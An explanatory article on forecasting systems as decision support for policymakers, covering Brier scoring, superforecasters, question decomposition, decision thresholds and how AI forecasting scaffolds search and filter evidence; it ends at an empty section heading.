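# Forecasting systems as decision support for policymakers: how they are built, tested and trusted

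## What forecasting systems are and how forecasts are scored

A forecasting system is an organised way of putting probabilities on future events so that people can act on them. It may be a panel of specialists, a tournament with thousands of volunteers, a betting market, a statistical model, or a program built on a large language model. Governments have always acted on guesses about the future, but a forecasting system states those guesses precisely enough to be checked against what happens.

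An official who asks whether a ceasefire will last until March gets a probability, say 35%. If the question concerns a quantity, such as next winter's asylum applications, the useful answer is a range, such as an 80% chance that the figure will fall between 20,000 and 45,000. The official also needs reasons, because without them nobody can question how the forecast was reached. The economics writer Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, adds that forecasting is often valuable in itself because it makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities in an orderly way.

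A forecast stated as a number is less open to misreading than one stated in words. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from 1961, when the US joint chiefs of staff put the odds of a successful invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs at roughly 30% but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, later said that they had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly thought it meant something better. Small differences in probability also matter, at least when they come from good forecasters. When researchers rounded the probabilities of superforecasters (people whose forecasts ranked among the most accurate in large scored tournaments) to the nearest ten percentage points, the forecasts became significantly less accurate.

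### Where forecasts come from

The familiar way for an official to get a forecast is to ask an expert on the country, disease or market in question. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied such experts since the 1980s, says in an interview (Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that they are very good at posing questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, but not very good at forecasting.

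In a scored crowd, many people give a probability on the same question. The organiser pools their answers, scores everyone once the outcome is known, and can then give more weight to people with better records. Metaculus is a platform that works this way. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi pool opinions by having traders buy and sell a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. A price of 43 cents amounts to a probability of about 43%, and anyone who thinks that is too low can profit by buying.

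Statistical models extend patterns in past data, as a weather model does. They are consistent and hard to beat where a long series of data exists. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForecastBench* that no such series exists for many important questions, such as whether someone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years.

AI forecasters use a large language model to research a question and return a probability. Unlike a weather model, they are not trained on data about the specific question. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they work through news and data much as a human forecaster would, but faster and more widely, and can write out their reasoning.

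In practice, markets, crowds and AI systems influence one another's forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that superforecasters answering ForecastBench's market questions in 2024 could see the current market price, and that one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. If the market, the crowd and the AI all give 36%, an official may be seeing the same forecast repeated rather than three independent estimates.

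### Questions that have an answer

Forecasts can be scored only if people can agree afterwards on what happened. A forecasting question is a question about the future that is precise enough for its answer to be beyond dispute later. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as yes, by what date and according to which source. *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, a call for contest entries from Astral Codex Ten, contrasts the poor question "Will 2027 be especially hot?" with the good question "Will NASA's GISTEMP data rank 2027 as the warmest year on record?" The second is good because it names the source that settles it.

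Precise wording makes it possible to score a forecast, though it can look pedantic. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, includes a sample question on whether the Philippines will see more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than its 30-day average over the 360 days before the forecasting round on 28 September 2025. The conflict database ACLED is used to settle the answer. This is much narrower than asking whether the Philippines is becoming less stable, but two people who disagree about stability can each give a probability, and their scores can be compared in January.

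Forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. For the riots question, that is the share of earlier 30-day periods in which the count exceeded its own recent average. For other questions, it is much harder to decide which events are of the same kind. Mellers and colleagues give the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster could count all heads of state, all autocrats, or only autocrats in a civil war, and each choice gives a different rate. Some thinkers have doubted that a unique event can have a probability. Others reply that every event is unique in some respect, and that whether it has comparable cases depends on how one defines the class.

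Trying several comparison classes before turning to the details of a case seems to help forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a US intelligence forecasting tournament in the 2010s, taught volunteers to do this and asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that comparison classes were the only principle with a significant positive correlation with accuracy. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tags were self-reports.

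### The Brier score

In 1950 G. W. Brier proposed a way of grading weather forecasts that is still the standard measure. For each yes/no question, take the probability *f* that the forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happens, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 to an event that happens, 0.3 to one that does not, and 0.9 to another that does not. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, so the score is 0.94 divided by 3, or about 0.313. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, because the gap is always 0.5. The forecaster leaned the right way on two of the three questions but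 still scored worse than that, because the confident miss contributed 0.81 of the 0.94 total.

The gap between forecast and outcome is squared because penalizing the plain distance would reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.30. An agency that graded its analysts by plain distance would therefore encourage them to report only 0% or 100%.

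Squaring removes the temptation. If the forecaster believes the probability is *p* and states *f*, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster's choice affects only the term (f − p)², which is zero exactly when the stated forecast f equals the forecaster's belief p. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. The Brier score is therefore what statisticians call strictly proper, meaning that stating one's real belief is the uniquely best strategy.

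The other term, p(1 − p), is the uncertainty that remains even when a forecaster reports the true probability. It is large for a coin toss and close to zero for tomorrow's sunrise. A Brier score therefore depends on the questions as well as the forecaster, and 0.10 on hard questions may show more skill than 0.05 on easy ones. It is safest to compare forecasters who answered the same questions on the same day.

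Even then, the sample can be smaller than it looks, because a single judgment can affect many forecasts. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, compared their forecasts with Polymarket's for 16 US Senate races as of the day before the November 2026 election. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won an Alaska race still too close to call. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and the market gave 43%. The Democrat won, so their squared errors were 0.23 and 0.32. But the superforecasters also rated the Democrats' chances higher than the market did in Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where Democrats also won, so much of their lead may come from one correct judgment about the national mood.

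Calibration is separate from the overall score. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance happen. Tetlock's experts were not well calibrated. He told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% confident of something, it happened more like 70% of the time. Good calibration alone is not very useful, however. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

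Statisticians can split a Brier score into parts that measure calibration and discrimination. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the usual methods suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and do not extend easily to mixed topics. If a calibration chart pools elections, oil prices and coups, the forecasts can look well calibrated because overconfidence on one topic cancels underconfidence on another.

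Older Brier scores can be on a different scale from the one used here. The Good Judgment Project used Brier's original version, which adds the squared error for "no" to the squared error for "yes" and so doubles the score on a yes/no question. Kokotajlo notes that the best superforecaster of the project's second year scored 0.14 on that scale. This is equivalent to 0.07 on the scale used here.

### The ForecastBench index

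Few officials will have a feel for whether 0.097 is good. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, now reports a friendlier number. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

The square root undoes the squaring, and the subtraction means that higher numbers are better. Harford quotes the standings in autumn 2026, and the Brier scores beside them were calculated by inverting the formula.

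| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and right every time | 100 | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | about 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI forecasters | 68.8 | about 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | about 0.138 |
| Always says 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Certain and wrong every time | 0 | 1 |

An index of 68.9 is the score a forecaster would get by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happens and 31.1% to every event that does not. It is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. A forecaster who gave 51% and 49% instead would be on the right side of 50% every time but would get an index of only 51.

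The square root means the index is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first said it was, then withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index reduces to the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which creates the incentive to exaggerate described above. This incentive weakens quickly as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions, the best strategy is already very close to honest forecasting, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds. The conversion comes after the averaging, so it doesn't change the ranking.

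A more practical difficulty is that the scores change over time. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and the AI systems have since answered others, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On questions drawn from markets and forecasting platforms, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus gives the superforecasters' score as 0.0830 and the market's as 0.1003, an advantage of 0.0173 for the superforecasters. To put the result back on the scale of an ordinary score, the institute then adds the average difficulty of all the market questions on the leaderboard. That average rose during 2026, so an index figure means little without its date. Between April and August, the superforecasters' index on these questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed.

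### From expert panels to language models

The practice of scoring political forecasts owes much to Tetlock. Harford recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed on fundamentals, and wondered what the word "expert" could then mean. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts were overconfident and, in the phrase that made the book famous, barely better than dart-throwing chimps. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat the experts, and that formal statistical models beat them by far more. Experts who drew on many small ideas, called "foxes", did better than "hedgehogs", who explained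 everything by one big idea.

The comparison of experts to dart-throwing chimps is often used to claim more than the original study supports. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the study gave participants no reason to excel, because there was no public contest and the experts had insisted on anonymity.

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete in forecasting geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. It gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers. Its best method of pooling forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. Tetlock and colleagues credit roughly ten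 percentage points of improvement each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to having people work in teams or markets.

The largest contribution, about 35 points, was statistical. The project averaged its forecasts and then pushed the average towards 0 or 1, because each person holds only part of the evidence. If many people reach 70% for partly different reasons, someone who knew all of those reasons would be more than 70% confident.

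Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters. By Kokotajlo's account, about 70% kept the title from one year to the next, although sceptics had expected their luck to run out. The label can mislead. As Slate Star Codex observed, 2% of forecasters will always be in the top 2%, and nothing in the data suggests that superforecasters are a different kind of person. Native talent doesn't explain all of their success, since they also benefited from working together. The project's own study, *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015), calls them "partly discovered and partly created". The questions were also of a particular sort, since most looked between a month and a year ahead and IARPA picked ones where a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%.

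Researchers began seriously testing large language models as forecasters in 2023 and 2024, and Karger and colleagues review the early attempts. Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-4, when simply asked for a probability, was much less accurate than a pooled human crowd. Schoenegger and colleagues found that an ensemble of 12 models rivalled the human forecasts in one tournament, though on too few questions to support a firm conclusion. In ForecastBench's first round, on 200 questions, leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo did about as well as the median of people with little or no forecasting experience, even when given news articles and crowd forecasts. Superforecasters were clearly more accurate. That gap had nearly closed by July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

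## From policy question to forecast to decision

The organisers of a test like ForecastBench can choose questions they know they can score, but officials rarely have that freedom. They start from a decision, such as where to station troops, and the question they most want answered is usually too broad to score. Someone has to break it into narrower questions before forecasters can start, and then work out what the answers mean for the decision.

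### Breaking the question into parts

RAND, an American policy research organisation, illustrates the process with the question of how NATO should posture its forces in Poland. A probability can't answer that, so RAND's analysts pick a strategic question on which the decision depends, in this case how likely Russia is to invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027. Then they look for smaller questions that bear on it, such as how long Russia will need to rebuild its offensive armoured forces once the fighting in Ukraine ends.

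RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes the layers of such a breakdown, a method the company Cultivate Labs adapted from techniques that US intelligence analysts use. The strategic question has drivers, which directly influence the answer, and a large driver may have sub-drivers. Signals are the next layer down, and they are specific events or measurements that show how a driver is trending. For the Baltic question, a driver might be Russia's military capacity, a sub-driver its armoured forces, and a signal the number of tanks in service. The signal still needs resolution criteria, so the forecast question might be whether the 2027 edition of *The Military Balance*, an annual survey of the world's armed forces, will list at least 3,000 Russian main battle tanks in active service.

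Once forecasters have answered the narrow questions, analysts combine the answers into a view of the broad one, a step that RAND calls recomposition. With a single sub-question, this is simple arithmetic. Suppose forecasters see a 40% chance that Russia rebuilds its armour by the deadline, and a 10% chance of an invasion if it does and 1% if it doesn't. The overall probability of an invasion is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%. If new evidence raises the chance of rebuilding to 70%, the overall probability rises to 7.3%, and an official can see which estimate caused the change.

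Several sub-questions are much harder to combine, because the answers usually depend on one another. If Russia has rebuilt its armour, it has probably also trained more crews, so multiplying the two probabilities as if they were unrelated would give the wrong result. Forecasters would have to judge every combination separately, and four yes/no questions have 16 combinations, while ten have 1,024. In practice, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks managers, data analysts and subject experts how the forecasts fit together, and presents the result as a dashboard, a summary report or an index. The forecasters' accuracy scores don't cover this step, so the scores could be excellent even if the experts combined the forecasts badly.

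People may also disagree about which drivers belong in the breakdown. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's breakdown and filling in one's own probabilities. Two ministries could do this to find out whether they disagree about how the world works or only about some of the probabilities.

In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman propose a newer version of the method, in which planners first write several plausible futures and then derive the drivers and signals from them. These scenarios help officials imagine sharp breaks with the past but don't show which future is more likely. Forecasts can provide those odds. When a question resolves in a surprising way, the planners re-examine the assumptions behind their scenarios.

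### Choosing which questions to ask

A broad issue can produce dozens of candidate questions, and forecasters have limited time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests a method for finding the informative questions. The researchers, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, applied it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but it would work for any distant outcome.

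An interviewer first asks an expert for the probability of this ultimate question. The expert then names events that could happen by some early date, are at least 10% likely, and would change that probability a lot. Together they choose the best one, and the expert gives the new probability if it happens. They then repeat the exercise for a later date, assuming the first event has occurred. The result is a conditional tree, a branching diagram in which each event shifts the probability of the ones below it. An interview took about an hour.

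The researchers ranked the resulting questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. Call the ultimate question U and the candidate question c. Then

Value of information = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *q* has moved from an old one *p*. For a yes/no question it equals q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The total is largest for a question whose answer would settle U completely. Dividing by that maximum gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

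Because the formula weights each change by its probability, a question about a dramatic event can be a poor choice. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of an invasion at 10%. One question has a 30% chance of a yes, and a yes would raise the forecast to 24%, while a no would lower it to 4%. This question removes about 13% of the uncertainty. Another question has only a 1% chance of a yes, but a yes would raise the forecast to 90%. It removes about 5.5%, because the answer will almost certainly be no, and a no would barely change the forecast.

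McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters then rated 13 of these questions and ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. But across all resolution dates, even the best interview question would have removed only 6.3% of the uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

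These ratings are eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds, and nobody can start checking them until 2030. The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because most of them had already passed a screen for informativeness, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions for popularity. The screen was rough, since forecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the question that eventually came top had failed it. A high rating also doesn't show that preventing the event would help, because an event can be an informative warning without causing the outcome.

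The other drawback is labour, since the project needed more than 20 interviews. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of the work. *CruxBench* (2026) tests this by asking models to come up with informative questions about future events.

### Questions that can be scored and questions that matter

Making a question precise often removes some of its meaning. One expert in the conditional-trees project proposed as a warning sign the development of an AI that plans and is strategically aware, in a sense defined by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The question writers asked instead whether Carlsmith would say by 2030, with at least 90% confidence, that such a system exists. That is much easier to settle, but the answer depends partly on how cautious Carlsmith is. The tank question similarly leaves out ammunition, crews and the Kremlin's intentions, which matter at least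 as much to the defence of Estonia.

Extra detail can recover some of the meaning. Another question in the project, about AI systems depriving people of basic freedoms, lists several ways this could happen. Each has its own threshold, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. This comes closer to the original worry but takes much more effort to read and forecast. The question writers tried to balance the two by looking for cases where a question would resolve yes even though the worry had not come true, or no even though it had.

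Time horizons create a similar tension. Forecasters can build a track record quickly on questions that resolve within months, but a decision to buy air defences has consequences for decades. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the US intelligence tournaments of the 2010s posed many questions in rapid succession because they were designed to study how accurate crowds could be. That was sensible for research on accuracy, but it didn't show whether the answers would have helped anyone make a decision.

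Officials can partly address this problem by using several signals with different flaws. If tank numbers, ammunition production and troop movements near the border all support the same conclusion, officials can be more confident in it than any one signal would justify. They still have to judge how well the signals together represent what they care about, which Brier scores don't measure.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

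Suppose that a government can protect a town against a flood. Protection costs C whether or not the flood comes. Without protection, a flood causes a loss of L, all of which protection would have prevented. If the probability of a flood is *p*, protecting costs C and doing nothing costs pL on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when C < pL, which is the same as

p > C/L

Under the cost–loss rule, long familiar in weather forecasting, a government should act when the probability of a loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the size of the loss. If protection costs $2 million and prevents a loss of $20 million, the threshold is 2/20, or 10%. Doing nothing costs an average of $1.4 million if the forecast is 7% and $1.8 million if it is 9%. Both are below $2 million, so the government should wait in either case, and paying to find out which forecast is better would waste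 money. But if a cheaper barrier cuts the cost of protection to $1.6 million, the threshold falls to 8%, and the government should wait if the forecast is 7% but build if it is 9%.

Protection rarely works perfectly. If the barrier prevents only half of the loss, the government should act when p > C/(0.5 × L), which raises the threshold from 10% to 20%. The rule minimises average cost, which suits a government that faces many decisions of moderate size. A small town that could not survive the loss might reasonably pay for protection at a lower probability.

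Policymakers often have a third option, such as commissioning an investigation, and the decision can then have two thresholds. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives an example from software testing at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. A failed test may reveal a real fault or may just be a glitch. Dismissing a real fault wastes two hours of a developer's time, undoing a harmless change wastes one hour, and asking a person to look takes 15 minutes either way. Dismissing the failure takes the least time on average if the probability of a real fault is below 12.5%, and undoing the change does if it is above 75%. Between those thresholds, asking a person to look is best, so an estimate of 30% that should have been 50% leads to the same decision.

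The thresholds also affect which questions are worth asking. In the earlier example, the forecaster puts an invasion at 10%. Suppose the government would act only above 30%. The first candidate question, which removed more uncertainty, would move the forecast to 24% or 4%. Both figures are below the threshold, so the answer wouldn't affect the decision. The second would occasionally move the forecast to 90%, which would lead the government to act. As *CruxBench* notes, measures based on uncertainty can rank questions differently from measures based on decisions.

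### Why a better score can be worth nothing

If each town in a group has a 20% chance of flooding, a forecaster who correctly says 20% for all of them has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and one who says 30% has an expected score of 0.17 (lower is better). A government that protects every town whose forecast risk is above 10% will protect all of them under either forecast, so the more accurate forecast does not improve the outcome.

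A much smaller error can be expensive if it changes the decision. Suppose that the true chance is 11% and a forecaster says 9%. The expected Brier score is only 0.0004 worse than if the forecaster had said 11%, a twenty-fifth of the gap in the previous example. But the government now waits when it should act. Waiting costs $2.2 million on average and protection costs $2 million, so the error wastes an average of $200,000 per town.

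The Brier score doesn't show this difference because it averages over every threshold an official might have. If the loss *L* is 1, the threshold *c* equals the cost of protection. Compared with perfect foresight, an official who protects needlessly wastes *c*, and one who fails to protect when the event comes wastes 1 − *c*. Suppose many officials, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, all use the same forecast *f*. If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below *f* has protected needlessly, and the average waste is *f*²/2. If it does happen, everyone with a threshold above *f* has failed to protect, and the average waste is (1 − *f*)²/2. In both cases, the average waste is half the Brier score.

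The Brier score averages performance over all decision thresholds, so it is a fair summary for someone who doesn't know how officials will use the forecasts. A flood agency that acts at a 10% probability has no use for an average that includes thresholds of 60% and 90%. *Probability Contracts* (2026) points to an alternative, the Murphy diagram, which compares forecasters at each threshold.

If a forecaster always gave the true probability, nobody would need to choose between these measures. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) states that no probability forecast leads to less avoidable expense than the true probabilities, at any threshold. Real forecasters make errors, and *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) warns that when two forecasters both do, the one with the better score may be less useful.

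Anyone validating a forecasting system for government should therefore ask which thresholds officials will use and check its accuracy there. For the flood agency, the main test is whether events the system puts just below 10% happen less than 10% of the time, and whether events it puts just above 10% happen more often than that. Larger errors also matter if they cross the threshold, such as a forecast of 3% for an event with a 15% chance. This check needs a lot of data. Among 100 independent events with a true chance of 10%, luck alone will typically move the observed share by about three percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes about 900 events, far more than most policy areas can supply in a year.

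### Measuring the value of forecasts to decisions

The problem also arises with real forecasting models. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a conventional European weather model with a machine-learning model called ArchesWeatherGen, using forecasts for 2021. On standard measures, the two predicted temperature 15 days ahead about equally well. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated growers deciding whether to protect their plants from frost. Using the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 15% for hardy plants that die only in severe cold, but raised costs by up to 11% for plants that mild cold can damage.

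In a third task, wind farms had to decide how much power to promise. The two models led to nearly the same costs, probably because the decision depended on the whole range of wind speeds rather than one part of it. Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost figures for decisions like these, so they made up plausible ones, and they assumed that everyone always takes the action with the lowest expected cost. The results show that the better model can depend on the decision, but they don't measure what any real grower would save.

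*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) ran a similar comparison on language models, asking four of them for the probability of rain and of rises in the price of Bitcoin. To compare two models, it put all decisions on a common scale and looked for the one in which one model had the largest advantage over the other. On one Bitcoin question, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had almost identical Brier scores of 0.283 and 0.284. But Gemini's largest advantage was 0.118, for someone acting at a probability of about 67%, while GPT-4o mini's was 0.042, for someone acting at about 37%. On a rain question, Gemini had the better Brier score, but Qwen-Plus was more useful to someone acting at about 23%.

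These were small, cheap models, and on the Bitcoin question both did worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, so their ranking has little bearing on the best AI forecasters of late 2026. The method does carry over, as does a warning about recalibration, the practice of adjusting a model's probabilities to match past frequencies. Feng and colleagues found that one common technique, temperature scaling, often backfired. In nearly half of the cases, the unadjusted forecasts were better by more than 0.05 for at least one decision.

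Telling an AI forecaster what is at stake may also be unwise. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which four AI systems reviewed computer code and gave probabilities, sometimes after being told that one kind of error was ten times as bad as the other. For all four, applying the decision threshold for this 10-to-1 case to these probabilities led to worse decisions than applying it to the probabilities they gave when the errors were equally bad. This suggests asking for the probability without mentioning the stakes, then applying the threshold separately. Separating the steps didn't make the systems useful reviewers, however, since they approved at most 2.25% of the code changes in the 10-to-1 case.

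How an organisation collects forecasts can also matter. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) analyses a theoretical model in which experts may revise their forecasts after feedback from one another. In this model, a decision maker who acts when the probability reaches 10% does better by keeping the experts' forecasts hidden from one another, even though a different feedback policy classifies the most cases correctly.

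A forecast's value also depends on what the official already knows. According to *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), a model that is less accurate than a market or a crowd can still improve the combined forecast by contributing different information. By the same logic, an excellent AI forecaster may add little for an official who already sees a market price that reflects the same news.

In 2025, a programme run by India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of the start of the monsoon to 38 million farmers. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* why the messages gave probabilities. A 30% chance that the first rains will be followed by a dry spell may be too risky for a family that lives off its crops, but acceptable to one with another income. A single instruction to plant or wait would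 not have suited both families.

The designers also compared the forecasts with what farmers could work out for themselves. In one region, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June. But if the rains haven't started by then, which a farmer can see, the chance rises to 42%. A forecast can easily be more accurate than the first estimate and still be less accurate than the farmer's own.

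Aitken and colleagues argue that the value of such forecasts should be judged by whether farmers change their decisions, rather than relying on one season's harvest. A farmer who buys drought-resistant seed because of a forecast may get a smaller crop in a wet year and still have made a sensible choice. This argument holds only if people understand the forecast and it is well calibrated. If a minister changes course after misreading a probability, the change is not evidence that the forecast was valuable.

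### What a single probability leaves out

The cost–loss rule depends on knowing the costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes an example in which one is missing. An event has a 30% chance, and failing to act when it happens costs 80, but the better choice also depends on the cost of acting needlessly. If that cost is 20, the expected cost of acting is 0.7 × 20 = 14 and that of holding back is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so it is better to act. If it is 40, the expected cost of acting rises to 28 and it is better to hold back.

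Officials' decisions are usually messier than this. NATO planners can't decide whether to send another brigade to Poland just from knowing there is a 4.6% chance that Russia will invade a Baltic state. They would need to know what the brigade costs, how much it would reduce the chance of an invasion or the damage from one, and whether air defences or stored equipment would do more for the same money. They would also need the reasons behind the 4.6%, to see what might change it. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* calls narrow forecasting questions "not that useful in isolation".

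Human forecasters could answer these follow-up questions, but convening a panel for each new option is slow and expensive. An AI forecaster can research another question in half an hour. For many decisions, that speed may help officials more than slightly more accurate forecasts would.

Officials can also use the follow-up answers to decide what to watch. In the Baltic example, the probability of an invasion was 4.6% overall, 10% if Russia rebuilds its armour and 1% if it doesn't. Suppose NATO's planners would reinforce Poland at any probability above 8%. Based on the overall figure, they would wait. But the conditional figures show that news about Russia's armour could change that decision, so the planners can prepare the reinforcements now and agree on what evidence would lead them to send them.

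## How an AI forecaster is built

Most AI forecasters start from a general-purpose language model that anyone can pay to use, such as GPT or Claude. Builders work mainly on the scaffold, the program around the model that directs its searches, repeated forecasts and final adjustment. A scaffold can be very small. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that xAI gave its model Grok each ForecastBench question and its usual search tools, then averaged eight forecasts. Other builders add many more stages. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people whose forecasting bots had won tournament prizes, and much of what follows about how these stages fail comes from those interviews.

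### Reading the question

The first stage turns the question, its resolution criteria and today's date into instructions for the model. Metaculus runs its own simple bots on a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt gives a summary of recent news, then asks the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". The model then gives a probability.

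Small misreadings at this stage can ruin a forecast. One bot forecast with near certainty that Google's share price would go above a given figure, because it had found that the price had already done so. Another misread a date in late May as being in the previous year. Metaculus's prompt includes the statement that the criteria "have not yet been satisfied", so that bots don't treat open questions as settled. One bot lost about 80 points on a single question because of a units error, in a series where even the best bots average less than 20 points a question.

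### Searching and filtering

In the next stage, the system turns the question into searches and collects the results as evidence. If the question is whether the United States will attack Venezuela before 2026, the searches might cover naval movements in the Caribbean, the president's statements and the Venezuelan economy. In early systems, the model wrote a few searches in advance and worked only with their results. In agentic search, the model reads the first results before choosing what to search for next.

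In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured how much search helped a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On past ForecastBench questions, its Brier score improved from 0.1230 without search to 0.1174 with searches written in advance and 0.1140 with agentic search. With a second search provider, the same two methods scored 0.1217 and 0.1182, so the choice of provider mattered about as much as the method. However, when Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model with different search set-ups in spring 2026, it found no clear difference between the leading ones.

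Tests on past questions can overstate the benefit of search, because a search engine may return an article that reveals the outcome. But Alur and colleagues also tested their system on 64 prediction-market questions that were still open. It scored 0.1002 with search. Without search it scored 0.3609, which is much worse than answering 50% every time.

Good research can be very specific. One builder described a bot that was asked how many "Freedom Cities" a website would list. The bot took an image of the page and counted 29 dots. It then found that the page dated from 2022 and that its author had since changed jobs, which made an update unlikely. It gave a 90% probability that the answer would be 29.

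A long search produces more text than a model handles well. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, has the model keep a summary of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and revise it after each search. This raised the Brier Index of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3 points and of Gemini 3 Flash by 2, but didn't help GPT-5.4. In a smaller test, discarding the older search results and keeping only the latest summary did no measurable harm. The agent in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) also summarizes its findings, but it decides when to do so, and the scaffold then removes everything except the question and that summary.

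Some scaffolds also filter what they find. Cassi AI, a company whose system is among the leaders on ForecastBench, screens articles for relevance and recency, because an old report that talks will begin "next week" is misleading without its date. Builders told Dhawka and colleagues about other problems, including too much weight on biased sources and details lost when one model summarised for another. One builder traced a bot's worst failure to a misread foreign-language website.

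An AI forecaster often can't access the best evidence. The evidence may be in an interactive dashboard that search engines don't index, or on a site that blocks automated visitors. For a government user, the most useful evidence may be in internal documents that a commercial forecaster can't see.

### Estimating a base rate

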